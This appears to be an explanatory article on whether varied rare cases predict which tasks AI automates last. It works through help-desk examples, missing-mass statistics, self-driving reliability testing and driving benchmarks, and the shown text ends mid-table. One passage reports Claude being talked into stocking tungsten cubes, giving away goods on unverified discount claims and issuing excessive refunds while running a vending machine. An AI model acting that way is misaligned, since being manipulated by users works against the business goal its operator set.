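# Do rare cases predict which tasks AI will take over last?

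## What does it mean to say that rare cases decide what is automated last?

A rare case, or edge case, is an uncommon situation that the usual way of doing a task does not cover, such as a taxi passenger falling ill on the motorway or a parcel with two addresses. Some researchers and engineers think rare cases determine the order in which artificial intelligence (AI) takes over human work. In their view, machines will be late to take over tasks that produce many different rare cases, even if people need little skill to do them. This conflicts with the common expectation that machines will take over simple work first and difficult work last.

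Most adults can learn to drive in some months, but few people ever prove a new theorem. Yet in November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a question about prime numbers that had been open since 1859. Independent mathematicians confirmed every step with proof-checking software (Williams, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*). Driverless taxis, meanwhile, were still spreading city by city. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, had reached 14 cities by September (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*) and had roughly 4,000 cars in October (Stumpf, 2026, *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*).

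So the tasks that are hard for people are not always the ones that are hard for machines. A mathematician needs a proof to work only once, and software can check it line by line. A taxi service has to get every trip right, among cyclists and roadworks, and a mistake can kill someone. Rare cases might explain why driving is harder to automate, but so might the ease of checking a proof or the harm a crash can do. Williams raises the possibility that the ability AI models use to prove theorems does not extend far beyond mathematics and coding, so that they could "solve the toughest math problems but struggle to plan a wedding".

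### Tasks, jobs and edge cases

A task is a piece of work with a recognisable result, and a job is the bundle of tasks that an employer pays one person to do. In *The AI Labor Debate* (2026), Teddy Tawil, a researcher at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, splits a portfolio manager's job into tasks that include sorting emails, drafting financial models, coaching junior staff, managing client relationships and forming investment theses. An AI system can take over one of these tasks and leave the rest. *AI can do work. Can it do a job?*, a March 2026 essay in the magazine The Argument, makes the same distinction and gives the example of AI systems passing the bar exam without displacing lawyers.

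The claim about rare cases concerns tasks. Applying it to jobs requires assuming that employers can cleanly separate the tasks in a job, and often they cannot. Tawil points out that a financial manager who hands the modelling to AI may still want to work through the model personally to understand its assumptions.

Full automation means that a system does a task without a person attending to each case. Under partial automation, the system does some cases or steps and people do the rest. Partial automation can still remove most of the labour. In an example Tawil uses, a shop replaces four cashiers with four checkout kiosks and keeps one employee to oversee them and step in when a kiosk cannot handle a purchase. Checkout is only partly automated, but three of the four positions are gone.

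Skill level is the education or training people need for a task, or the wage they earn for doing it. These measures usually rise together, but an experienced removal worker may have learned a great deal on the job and hold no certificate.

An edge case is by definition a situation that seldom arises, but a large fleet meets the same situation far more often than a single driver does. Waymo gave 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September 2026, or about 51,000 a day (Hubbard, *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, 2026). A situation that arises once in 100,000 rides would come up in that fleet about every two days. A human driver who gives 5,000 rides a year would meet it about once in twenty years, and most drivers would retire without learning much from it. Drivers usually cope anyway by drawing on their general knowledge of people and roads. A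 company that runs a driverless fleet has to make sure in advance that its system will cope too.

### How often, and how varied

The phrase "a lot of edge cases" can mean that rare cases make up a large share of the work or that they are of many different kinds. People speak of a long tail when there are many kinds, each of them rare, that together make up a noticeable share of the work. The claim about automation order depends mostly on the number of kinds, as the invented example below shows.

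Suppose a company runs two help desks. At both, 95% of requests are ordinary and 5% are edge cases. The first desk resets passwords, and its edge cases come in five kinds, such as a customer who has changed surname or lost access to the email account on file. Each kind turns up once in 100 requests. The second desk settles claims for damaged parcels, and its edge cases come in 500 kinds, each turning up once in 10,000 requests. For example, a dog opened the box, half a cello arrived, or the recipient died while the parcel was in transit.

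Suppose an AI system takes over both desks, handles ordinary requests from the start, and can handle each kind of edge case once it has seen one example. The useful quantity is then the unseen share, the probability that the next request is an edge case of a kind the system has not seen. The probability that a kind with frequency *p* has not appeared in *n* requests is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Summing this over all kinds of edge case, weighted by frequency, gives an expected unseen share of 5% × (1 − *p*)ⁿ, where *p* is 0.01 for the password desk and 0.0001 for the parcel desk.

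| Requests so far | Unseen share, password desk | Unseen share, parcel desk |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 5% |
| 100 | 1.8% | 4.95% |
| 1,000 | 0.0002% | 4.5% |
| 10,000 | practically zero | 1.8% |
| 100,000 | practically zero | 0.0002% |

The parcel desk needs a hundred times as much experience to reach the same point. If edge cases made up 20% of the password desk's requests instead of 5%, but still came in the same five kinds, the system would meet each kind sooner, and the unseen share after 100 requests would fall to about 0.3%. Frequency still matters, because the unseen share can never exceed the total share of rare cases. Variety therefore matters little in a task with hardly any rare cases, unless a single failure is very damaging.

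Anthropic had a problem like the parcel desk's when it let Claude manage an office vending machine. According to The Argument, employees talked Claude into stocking tungsten cubes. Claude also gave away goods to customers who merely claimed to have a discount code, and once Anthropic had dealt with that, it gave out excessive refunds and store credits. Each fix dealt with one kind of problem and left the next. The Argument instead concludes that Claude had lost sight of the goal of making a profit, and notes that the business began to make money after Anthropic added a second AI as chief executive. Both readings fit the events. If the second is right, an AI with a better grasp of the goal could handle many kinds of rare case at once, and counting the kinds would overstate the difficulty.

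The invented example relies on the same point, because it assumes the system learns each kind separately. People mostly don't learn that way. Much of the claim depends on how far AI systems do, which is an empirical question.

### A claim that could turn out false

The testable claim is that, among tasks of similar value, those with more varied rare cases are automated later, and that knowing a task's skill level does little to improve the prediction.

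"Pass to AI" here means full automation in ordinary commercial use, since a successful demonstration shows only that the system can do the common cases. "Value" means the total amount that buyers and employers spend on having people do the task. Comparing tasks of similar value matters because companies have more reason to automate tasks that cost them more. Tawil notes that top lawyers often bill more than $1,000 an hour, which gives firms a strong reason to use AI wherever they can. A dull, uniform task on which hardly anyone spends money may stay with people for decades because no company bothers to automate it. Total spending is a better measure of value than the hourly wage because wages are one of the measures of skill, so holding them equal would remove most of the differences in skill that the claim is about. Tasks with equal total spending can still differ in wages, since millions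 of low-paid hours can add up to the same amount as a few thousand expensive ones.

"Adds little" here means that, once we know how varied each task's rare cases are, learning how much training the tasks require would hardly improve our guess about the order in which they will be automated. This is the bolder half of the claim, and it could be false even if the other half is true, since variety and skill might both delay automation.

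The claim that rare cases decide what is automated last is often confused with a weaker one, that rare cases slow every automation project. The weaker claim is easy to believe, but it has no bearing on the order in which tasks are automated. If rare cases added five years to every project, skill level could still determine which tasks went first.

The claim can also mean that rare cases leave some human work behind after automation, such as the job of the employee who watches the checkout kiosks. This could be true whatever order tasks are automated in. Tawil uses "long tail" for the related idea that some jobs contain a tail of tasks that are difficult to automate, so people keep those jobs in a changed form. For the portfolio manager, one such task is gathering information at conferences and on site visits. That is a hard task within a job, which is different from a rare case within a task,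 because the manager may visit companies every month without anything unusual happening.

Messiness is also distinct from rare cases. The Argument recommends messiness as the best guide to job loss, by which it means that instructions are ambiguous and the outcome matters more than the steps. Its example is a lawyer who is about to settle a trust dispute between siblings when the client decides to go to court instead. That change of mind may be a rare case, but a task can also be messy every time, as when a designer's clients never quite know what they want.

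### Who relies on the claim

Tawil sorts the public debate about AI and jobs into three loose camps. The alarmed, among them Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei and the economist Anton Korinek, expect AI to replace a large share of white-collar labour over roughly the next decade. The patient, such as the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor and the economist Daron Acemoglu, expect the change to take several decades or longer. The excited expect AI to create more opportunities for workers than it eliminates. They include the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Garry Tan and, with more reservations, the economist David Autor.

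On this map, edge cases are one of the patient camp's four reasons for expecting slow adoption, along with brittleness, current models' inability to keep learning as they work, and friction inside organisations. Because AI systems struggle with unusual situations, companies must test and revise them repeatedly to make them reliable before using them, especially where errors are dangerous. Tawil cites this to explain why reliable self-driving systems took more than two decades, and why medical AI often does well in tests but disappoints in clinics. Edge cases also limit the savings from automation. If a system is right 99% of the time and nobody can tell in advance which 1% is wrong, a person may still have to check all of its output.

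This argument is about the speed of automation, and it is closer to the first weak claim than to the strong one. Someone can accept it without having a view on whether taxi driving or tax law will be automated first. Autor and other cautious optimists rely on the second weak claim, since they expect the tasks that resist automation to keep up demand for human workers.

The alarmed do predict an order, but for reasons other than rare cases. Amodei expects entry-level white-collar jobs to be hit early. In Tawil's account of this camp's case, truck drivers, office clerks, paralegals and even highly paid lawyers are among those at risk. Therapists, judges, construction workers and food service workers are likely to be safe for now, because of the difficulty of robotics, professional licensing and customers' preference for dealing with a person. The variety of cases might be one reason robotics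 is difficult, but the argument does not depend on it.

Engineers who have worked on self-driving cars come closest to making the strong claim. Andrej Karpathy, who led that work at Tesla from 2017 to 2022, calls the slow progress from a good demonstration to a reliable product a "march of nines", though he says it takes longest in tasks where failure has severe consequences.

### Evidence for and against

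Any test needs a way to count a task's rare cases that does not depend on how well the AI system performs. If every case the system gets wrong is counted as rare, the tasks automated last will have the most rare cases by definition, and no result could contradict the claim. The count has to come from how people did the work before automation, using evidence such as call logs, incident reports and how often workers stopped to ask a supervisor.

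With such a measure, the claim would gain support if AI regularly took over the more varied of two equally valuable tasks later, both among tasks that need a university degree and among tasks that need a week's training. Changes within a single task could also provide evidence. Suppose an AI system failed to automate a parcel company's claims desk, but succeeded once the company refused all claims outside ten standard categories. The drop in variety would be the likely cause, because the skill level and the quality of the AI would have stayed the same.

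A late project or a surviving job supports only the weaker claims, and employment figures can be ambiguous too. Tawil reports a November 2025 study by Stanford researchers that found a 16% relative decline in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI, and no such change for older workers. The difference could reflect skill, since the least experienced workers lost out, or variety, since juniors often hand unusual cases to senior staff. Separating the two explanations would take data on which cases each group handled.

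Several findings would count against the claim. Tasks with a long tail might be automated early, or uniform tasks might still be done by people even though automating them would pay. Another property of tasks might also predict the order of automation better. One candidate, which Tawil describes, is how easily software can check an answer. Current training methods work best where checking is easy, so models should improve more slowly on tasks whose results are hard to judge. If checkable tasks with a long tail were automated early and uncheckable tasks without one were automated late, variety would be the wrong thing to measure. The most damaging finding would be that AI systems handle the first example of a new kind as well as the hundredth, because the parcel desk's 500 kinds of trouble would then delay automation no more than the password desk's five.

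## How much does a long tail raise the cost of making a system reliable?

The two help desks in the invented example had rare cases that were all equally rare, but in real work some rare cases are rarer than others. A taxi driver may meet a closed road every week, a flooded one every other year and a loose horse once in a career. How much experience a system needs before it is reliable depends on how steeply the frequencies fall from the common cases to the rare ones.

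### A model of the tail

Suppose every case belongs to one of many types. Type 1 is the most common and occurs with probability *p*₁, type 2 with probability *p*₂, and so on down to the rarest. Cases arrive independently, and the probabilities never change. As at the help desks, the system needs only one example of a type to handle it from then on, so its failure rate is the share of cases whose type it has not yet seen.

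If *p*ᵢ is the probability of type *i*, the help-desk calculation extends to types of any frequency, and the expected unseen share after *n* cases is:

U(*n*) = *p*₁(1 − *p*₁)ⁿ + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)ⁿ + *p*₃(1 − *p*₃)ⁿ + …

Statisticians call this quantity the missing mass. Berend and Kontorovich (2011) note in *The Missing Mass Problem* that it always falls towards zero as *n* grows, and they study how fast.

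For a task with a fixed number of types, *N*, they prove that the expected unseen share after *n* cases is at most about 0.37 × *N*/*n*, once *n* is larger than *N*. The worst case is a task with one common type and many rare ones, each with a probability of about 1/*n*. The parcel desk, with one ordinary type and 500 rare ones, is very close to this worst case. Its unseen share after 10,000 requests was 1.8%, which is also the limit for 501 types, so no task with that many types could have a larger expected share.

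The limit is useful only to someone who knows how many types there are, and in open-ended work nobody does. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues, 2024), a study by Bosch engineers, describes the variability of driving in open traffic as practically infinite.

### Thin tails and heavy tails

After *n* cases, a system has seen nearly all the types that are much more common than 1 in *n* and almost none of those that are much rarer. The share of future cases that belong to unseen types is therefore close to the combined probability of all types rarer than 1 in *n*.

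A thin tail raises the cost very little. Take a geometric tail, in which each type is half as common as the one before (1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on). After 1,000 cases the system has met roughly the first ten types, and all the others together have a probability of about 1 in 1,000. More exactly, the unseen types have a total probability of about 1.4/*n* after *n* cases, so ten times the experience cuts failures tenfold. Berend and Kontorovich prove that this total falls at least as fast as 1/*n* whenever there is a limit on how many types can have frequencies within a factor of two of one another.

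A heavy tail has no such limit. The standard example is a power law, in which *p*ᵢ is proportional to 1/*i*ˢ, with *s* greater than 1. At *s* = 2, the second type is a quarter as common as the first, but the 101st is only 2% rarer than the 100th. The further down the ranking one goes, the more types have about the same rarity.

After *n* examples, the system has seen roughly those types with a probability of at least 1 in *n*, and the number of such types is proportional to *n* to the power 1/*s*. The combined probability of all types beyond rank *k* is proportional to *k* to the power −(*s* − 1), so the unseen share falls as *n* to the power −(*s* − 1)/*s*. The formulas in *Consistent estimation of the missing mass for feature models* (2019) lead to the same power through the number of types seen exactly once.

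Cutting failures tenfold takes 100 times as many cases at *s* = 2, where the power is −1/2, and a million times as many at *s* = 1.2, where the power is −1/6. The table shows how many cases the model system needs to reach each level of reliability.

| Tail | 90% | 99% | 99.9% | 99.99% | Cost of one more nine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each type half as common as the last | 14 | 140 | 1,400 | 14,000 | 10 times the cases |
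| Power law, *s* = 2 | 48 | 4,800 | 480,000 | 48 million | 100 times the cases |
| Power law, *s* = 1.2 | 1.8 million | 1.8 trillion | 1.8 × 10¹⁸ | 1.8 × 10²⁴ | 1 million times the cases |

At *s* = 1.2, a system that learns one type at a time will never be reliable in practice. Comparing the other two rows is more relevant to the order in which tasks are automated. If 90% reliability is good enough, the heavier tail adds only 34 cases to the requirement. If users insist on 99.99%, it raises the requirement from 14,000 cases to 48 million. Varied rare cases should therefore greatly delay a task's automation only when people also demand high reliability.

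These values of *s* are illustrations. Theory cannot supply the right value for a given task, so the shape of the tail has to be estimated from data. Berend and Kontorovich show that, without some restriction on the tail, no rate of improvement, however slow, is guaranteed for every task.

### Estimating the unseen share from a log

A log of past cases is enough to estimate the chance that the next case will be of a type not yet in the log. The estimate is the number of types that appear exactly once divided by the total number of cases. If a company has sorted 10,000 support tickets by type and 120 types appear only once, the chance that the next ticket is of a new type is about 120/10,000, or 1.2%.

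This is the Good–Turing estimate, which Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed at Bletchley Park in the 1940s while working on the Enigma cipher. According to *Optimal estimation of high-order missing masses, and the rare-type match problem* (2023), it is arguably still the most popular way to estimate the unseen share, also called the missing mass. It works because a type of probability *p* appears exactly once in *n* cases with probability *n* × *p* × (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻¹. Adding this up over all types and dividing by *n* gives the unseen share after *n* − 1 cases, so the estimate is too high only by the tiny amount that one more case would remove.

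For the support tickets, the likely error is one or two tenths of a percentage point. The estimate is relatively more accurate when the tail is heavy, because a heavy tail produces more one-off types to count. The convergence rate in *On consistent estimation of the missing mass* (2018) accordingly improves as *s* falls towards 1.

Comparing the same count at two log sizes can indicate how steep the tail is. If the first 1,000 tickets had contained 38 one-off types, the estimated unseen share would have fallen from 3.8% to 1.2% as the log grew to 10,000. A tenfold larger log would have cut the share by a factor of about three, the square root of ten, which fits *s* = 2. At that rate, the company would need about a million tickets to reach 0.12%.

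The log can date from before automation, so the estimate can be used in a fair test of the claim about rare cases. But the estimate depends on how finely the tickets are sorted. "A dog opened the box" and "a fox opened the box" can be two types seen once each or one type seen twice, and every extra distinction raises the estimate. Two tickets should count as different types only if the system has to be taught to handle them separately, which is hard to know before trying it.

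### The march of nines

Karpathy reached a similar view from experience. In *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he explained why self-driving had taken so long. In about 2014 a Waymo car took him on a perfect drive around Palo Alto, and he thought the technology was very close. But a demonstration that works 90% of the time has only the first nine of reliability. The system then has to reach 99%, 99.9% and so on. Each step cuts failures tenfold, and Karpathy said that "every single nine is the same amount of work".

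Karpathy estimates that the team at Tesla gained two or three nines of reliability in about five years. He includes serious software among the tasks where the harm from failures slows progress, since one mistake can leak the personal data of millions of people.

In the model, Karpathy's rule that each nine takes equal work holds exactly if the tail is geometric and work means the number of types that engineers have to teach the system. With that tail, about three more types always cut failures tenfold. With a power law at *s* = 2, each nine requires the system to cover ten times as many types as the nine before, and at *s* = 1.2 it requires 100,000 times as many. If work means collecting cases, the rule fails even for the geometric tail, because each nine takes ten times as many cases as the one before.

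Each nine can still take equal effort if the supply of data grows exponentially. When a fleet's total mileage doubles every year, it grows tenfold in 3.3 years, a hundredfold in 6.6 years and a millionfold in 20. Nines then arrive at regular intervals that depend on how steep the tail is. At *s* = 2, gaining two nines in five years would require the data to double every four and a half months, and gaining three would require doubling every three months. A carmaker that has just begun to collect recordings from its customers' cars could sustain that growth for a while, but not indefinitely, because the number of cars is limited.

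Better use of the data can have the same effect. Engineers can set cars to upload only unusual moments, so that labelling work grows more slowly than mileage, or they can build a model that learns more from each example. Karpathy's rule is one engineer's summary of one project, and he was vague about the number of nines ("I don't know what it is"). The rule fits either a thin tail with steady effort or a heavy tail with a rapidly growing fleet.

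Patel objected that much of the decade went into basic perception and common sense, which newer AI models already have. Moving AI into a new line of work might then be more like moving a working self-driving car to another city. Karpathy was not convinced that today's models offer "magical generalization completely out of the box".

### The cost of proving reliability

A company also has to show that its system is reliable, and the cost of doing so rises with each additional nine of reliability, whatever the shape of the tail. If a system fails with probability *F* on each trial, the chance that it gets through *n* trials without failing is (1 − *F*)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5% when *n* is about 3/*F*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. So if a system completes *n* trials with no failures, its tester can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*. A thousand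 trials without a failure support a claim of 99.7% reliability, and each further nine takes ten times as many trials.

*Driving to Safety* (2016), by Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the research organisation RAND, applies this reasoning to self-driving cars. In 2013, 1.09 people died for every 100 million miles that Americans drove. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars have no higher death rate, a company would need to drive them 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour, would take 12.5 years to do that.

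This is a minimum, since real cars will sometimes be in fatal crashes. Kalra and Paddock calculate that estimating a death rate of that size to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, during which about 96 deaths would be expected. Showing that the cars are 20% safer than human drivers would take 11 billion miles, or about 500 years for the same fleet. More common events take fewer miles to test. About 3.9 million miles without a reported injury would be enough to show that the cars match the human rate of reported injuries.

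Fleets have since grown far beyond 100 cars. In March 2026 Waymo was driving over 4 million miles a week, about ten times what Kalra and Paddock's hypothetical fleet would cover. By the end of June, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles with no one at the wheel, just short of the RAND minimum.

Driving 275 million miles is enough only if there are no deaths. With one death, the requirement rises to about 435 million miles. The human death rate used as the benchmark has also changed. *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems*, a paper by Scanlon, Kusano and other Waymo researchers, puts the American rate for 2024 at 1.20 deaths per 100 million miles, which lowers the minimum to about 250 million miles.

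Waymo's main comparison counts crashes that caused death or serious injury. Its cars had about three, while human drivers covering the same distance in the same areas would have had about 58. Showing that a system is this much safer takes far fewer miles than showing that it is 20% safer.

### Why fixing failures one by one can stall

Counting failures shows how often a system fails, but not whether it fails in a few ways or many. Philip Koopman, an engineer who has worked on self-driving car safety for about 30 years, illustrated the difference at a NASA workshop with *Software Risk and Autonomy* (2018). He imagined two cars that each meet a dangerous surprise once every million miles and each drive a billion test miles.

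Suppose two cars each meet a surprise once every million miles, and engineers test each car for a billion miles. The first car's surprises come in 100 types, each occurring once every 100 million miles. Engineers see every type about ten times, and if their repairs work, no surprises remain. The second car's surprises come in 100,000 types, each occurring once every 100 billion miles. Engineers see only about 1% of these types, and repairing all of those increases the distance between surprises from 1 million miles to 1.01 million. Under the tail model, halving the second car's surprises would take about 69 billion miles of testing.

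Before the repairs, both cars fail equally often, so counting failures cannot tell them apart. The Good–Turing estimate can, because it uses the share of surprises seen only once to estimate the chance that the next one is new. Each car meets about 1,000 surprises in the billion miles. For the car with 100 types, almost none of these would be seen only once, so the next surprise would almost certainly be familiar. For the car with 100,000 types, about 990 would be seen only once, so the chance that the next surprise is new would be about 99%.

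In a blog post, *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018), Koopman concluded that a heavy tail could make it impossible to reach acceptable safety by testing cars on the road and fixing the failures. In that case, a car would also have to recognise and cope with situations it had never met. Koopman treated the heavy tail as a hypothesis.

The imaginary car with 100,000 types of surprise is also an extreme case, because all of them are equally rare. In a power-law tail, some surprises are much more common than others, so early fixes help a lot and progress slows but doesn't stop. Waymo's figures suggest that any ceiling on avoiding serious crashes is well above the average human driver's level, at least in the cities where Waymo operates and with remote staff on call.

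Koopman still makes this argument in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* (2026). He notes that companies have spent tens of billions of dollars and found too many edge cases to catch them all. In his view, they need to catch enough of them to make the remaining risk acceptable. He thinks that is easily a decade away, if it is possible at all, and that companies will meanwhile depend on remote staff for the cases their cars cannot handle.

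### What the model assumes

The most important assumption is that the system learns nothing about one type from another. Self-driving car developers disagree about how far this is true. One told Tech Brew (2026) that learning to drive by rote takes hundreds of millions of miles, but that a system able to reason about how people behave needs far fewer.

Suppose the system in this model can generalise, and handles 90% of the cases whose type it has never met. Its failure rate is then a tenth of the unseen share, and at *s* = 2 it reaches 99% reliability after 48 cases instead of 4,800. But if its ability to generalise stays fixed, each further nine of reliability, such as going from 99% to 99.9%, still takes 100 times as many cases. To become reliable enough without that many cases, a system has to get better at handling new types as it gains experience, or start out so good at it that the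 remaining failures are acceptable.

Other assumptions make the model too optimistic. It assumes one example is enough, but training usually works by reducing the average error over all the data. Mobileye, which develops driver-assistance and self-driving systems, points out that a failure with probability *p* adds only about *p* to that average, so training does little to correct rare failures. Extra training aimed at a particular problem can also fail. Koopman cites a school district that tried and failed to help Waymo's cars learn to stop for school buses.

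The model also treats the list of types as fixed, but new types can appear. Abrecht and colleagues give the example of electric scooters, which were missing from many of the datasets engineers use to train detection systems, so a system would generally classify a scooter rider as a pedestrian. Familiar things can also combine into new types. In Koopman's example, a car stops at a stop sign on a post and then drives on, but if a construction worker is holding the sign, the car has to wait until the worker turns it round. A system trained on plenty of signs, poles and people may still get this wrong. If 20 yes-or-no features of a scene could each change the right response, there would be more than a million combinations to learn.

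The model gives all failures equal weight, whereas safety engineers weight how often a failure happens by how much harm it does. A parcel company might accept an unseen share of 5% if the worst result is a wrongly paid claim, but a taxi company could not if the worst result is a death. Two tasks with identical tails could therefore reach full automation many years apart.

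## Can an AI system handle a rare case that it has never met?

The calculations so far assume that a system learns each type of rare case separately. People typically learn to drive in under a hundred hours, and a driver who has never met a loose horse still knows to slow down for one. An AI system with the same ability would not have to learn each type separately, and the variety of a task's rare cases would be a poor guide to when AI takes it over.

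Much of the evidence comes from driving, because engineers have collected rare road scenes and scored many systems on them.

### The curse of rarity

Engineers who think rare cases need their own data can point to how neural networks learn. Training adjusts the network's internal numbers in many small steps. At each step, a program computes an adjustment from each example in a batch and applies the average. Uneventful driving contains almost no information about avoiding crashes, so the adjustments from those examples point in more or less random directions. They cancel out in the long run, but in any one batch they leave noise that can hide the effect of the few informative examples.

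Liu and Feng (2024) named the problem in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*. They prove that discarding the uneventful examples cuts the variance of the average adjustment to the network by a factor of at least 1/*ρ*, where *ρ* is the share of examples that matter for safety. Variance is inversely proportional to the number of examples, so if one example in a million matters, a network that trains on everything would need at least a million times as many examples to estimate the adjustment equally precisely.

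The proof assumes that uneventful examples contribute nothing on average and that they produce adjustments about as large as those from critical examples. The second assumption is realistic mainly at the start of training, when the network's weights are still close to random.

According to Liu and Feng, existing methods for unbalanced data can handle up to about 1,000 common cases for each rare one, but in driving the ratio often exceeds a million to one. The problem also gets worse as cars become safer, because they have fewer dangerous moments to learn from.

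This account differs from the tail model because Liu and Feng say it is not essential whether the frequencies of dangerous events form a long tail. Even a single type of event is hard to learn if it is rare enough. In traffic, weather, road layout and other people's behaviour also give each danger many forms. On this view, a task whose only serious failure is one very rare accident might also be automated late, although engineers could deliberately collect or simulate examples of a single known danger.

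### Training and testing on the moments that matter

If uneventful data hides the signal, the obvious remedy is to remove it. Feng, Sun and colleagues did this to test self-driving cars in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*. They put a self-driving car in simulated traffic and trained the surrounding cars to make a dangerous manoeuvre at a well-chosen moment. In one experiment they deleted the 99.3% of time steps that were not critical. A network trained on the remaining steps learned to cause crashes, while a network trained on all of them made no progress.

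A car that crashes in hostile traffic may still be safe in normal traffic, so the researchers had to correct for the hostility. The car crashed in about 3 of every 1,000 tests in hostile traffic, against about 1.6 in 10 million in normal simulated traffic. The researchers weighted each crash by how much less likely it would have been with ordinary drivers, and the weighted crash rate matched the normal one. Estimating that rate to within 30% took about 91,000 tests instead of 190 million. Across all their experiments, the method made testing 1,000 to 100,000 times faster.

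This greatly reduces the testing needed to prove that the car is reliable, at least for the dangers that the simulated traffic can produce. It does not make the car safer, and Feng and colleagues left training the car for later work.

In July 2026, University of Michigan Engineering's *Self-driving cars* (2026) reported that this work had improved a vehicle's safety performance by 90% at the university's test track, by training on near misses as well as crashes. In simulated testing, near misses are about a thousand times as common as crashes, and they include manoeuvres that worked. Liu and Feng had argued in a 2022 preprint of their article that crash records alone might not be enough, because a network needs to learn from successes as well as failures. If the improvement means 90% fewer crashes, it adds one nine of reliability.

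### Generating rare scenes

Engineers can also create rare cases in a simulator, but this is useful only if the simulated accidents resemble real ones. *Learning naturalistic driving environment with statistical realism* describes a simulator of a real roundabout that produced 1.25 crashes per 10,000 kilometres, compared with 1.21 on the real road. The mix of crash types and their severity also agreed with police reports from 2016 to 2020.

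Some newer simulators are world models, neural networks that predict how a scene will unfold after a given action. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, describes rare events as too sparse for a system to learn by imitation and too diverse for any fixed set of tests. A world model could help with both problems by generating endless new variations. In *Model-Based Policy Adaptation for Closed-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025), researchers adapted existing driving systems using data about what would have happened if the car had acted differently. The adapted systems still performed best of those tested in scenes outside the training set, including dangerous ones.

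Simulation is limited because its realism comes from records of the past. A simulator fitted to a roundabout's crashes from 2016 to 2020 will reproduce the kinds of crash that happened there and can recombine them, but nothing in those records would lead it to generate a new kind of vehicle. Simulation therefore reduces the number of real examples a system needs of known dangers, but it does not prepare the system for new ones, such as the first electric scooters.

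### Reasoning about the unfamiliar

A general model might not need an example of the scooter, because large AI models learn from text and images that cover far more of the world than any fleet drives through. If a model has learned what a scooter is, how people ride one and what a fall does to the rider, it could work out that it should leave more room. Liu and Feng list better generalisation and reasoning among the remedies for the curse of rarity, and they think this is possible because a human can learn to drive in a hundred hours.

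NVIDIA built a driving model on this idea. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes a system that writes a short explanation linking what the cameras show to a driving decision, then plans a path to match. Compared with a version that planned the path without writing anything, it planned up to 12% more accurately on difficult cases, and in simulation it left the road 35% less often and had 25% fewer close encounters. The system produces a plan in 99 milliseconds, and NVIDIA has tested it on city streets.

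Cutting failures by 35% adds about a fifth of a nine of reliability. The gain also doesn't show how much the written reasoning contributes. *How Much Should a VLA Trust Its Reasoning?* (Seo and Joa, 2026) examined this in the later Alpamayo 1.5 by deleting the reasoning just before the model planned its path. (A VLA, or vision-language-action model, takes in images and text and produces actions.) The model passed 243 of 300 simulated scenes without its reasoning, 252 with it, and 262 when a small added controller decided, step by step, how strongly the reasoning should influence the path.

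The reasoning helped slightly, and at full strength it sometimes did harm. In one scene it called for a lane change that the road did not allow, and the car's plan followed the reasoning. Seo and Joa cite a finding that fewer than half of one driving model's written explanations matched the scene. The nine-scene difference is small enough to be partly luck. NVIDIA trained a model without reasoning, which is a different test from deleting the reasoning from a model that has learned to rely on it.

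### Scores on rare road scenes

Waymo has published a collection of rare scenes that anyone can use to test a driving model. To build it, Xu, Lin and colleagues (2025, *WOD-E2E*) searched 6.4 million miles of driving logs. Automatic filters kept 0.1% of the distance, and human reviewers then rejected about 70% of that. The collection has 4,021 segments of 20 seconds each, in 11 categories that include construction zones, cyclists and debris. The scenes include a flock of birds on the road and a falling scooter.

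For every scene, trained raters give each of three possible five-second paths a mark out of 10. A model's planned path gets the mark of the best-rated path it stays close to and loses marks as it strays, but never scores below 4. A score of 8 therefore does not mean the model handled 80% of the scenes.

A driving model called RAP scored 8.043 in 2025. In May 2026, *DriveMA* (2026) reported 8.079, and in October Seo and Joa reached 8.135 by adding their controller to Alpamayo 1.5, which NVIDIA had trained on a different vehicle with different cameras. They left the model unchanged, used fixed rules to convert Waymo's images and the planned paths, and trained only the controller on Waymo scenes. This is good evidence that what a driving model learns in one setting can carry over to rare scenes recorded in another.

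It is weaker evidence for reasoning in words. In November, *GGDriver* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) scored 8.110 with a small planner that contains no language model and writes no explanations. For each path it considers, the planner re-examines in full detail the parts of the image that the path would cross. Adding detail from randomly chosen parts of the image made its plans worse. Handling many of these rare scenes may therefore depend on noticing a small object in the right place, which takes good vision but no special knowledge of the world.

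The benchmark is a limited test of unfamiliar cases because it contains no ordinary scenes to compare with the rare ones, and its training and test scenes come from the same categories. The closest available comparison is between the overall score and the score on the "Spotlight" group, which Waymo's staff picked out as challenging. The smaller *DriveMA* model scored 7.251 on that group and 8.060 overall. Some of the difference may arise because the best available path in a hard scene earns a lower score.

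### Ordinary and altered versions of the same route

Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz (2026) measured the gap directly in *Fail2Drive*. They built 100 pairs of short routes in CARLA, a widely used driving simulator. Both routes in a pair have the same location, traffic and goal, but one contains a standard CARLA situation and the other contains that situation with one change that makes it unfamiliar. For example, an animal crosses instead of a pedestrian, or trucks block both lanes instead of one.

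Seven systems that had learned to drive from data each lost between 11% and 32% of their successes on the altered routes, or 22.8% on average. The table shows five of them and a planner that follows hand-written rules.

| System | What it works from | Success, familiar | Success, altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orion | Cameras and a language model | 52.0% | 46.0% |
| HiP-AD | Cameras | 70.7% | 56.7% |
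| TransFuser++ | Cameras and laser scanner | 78.5% | 61.1% |
| SimLingo | One camera and a vision-language model | 79.3% | 55.0% |
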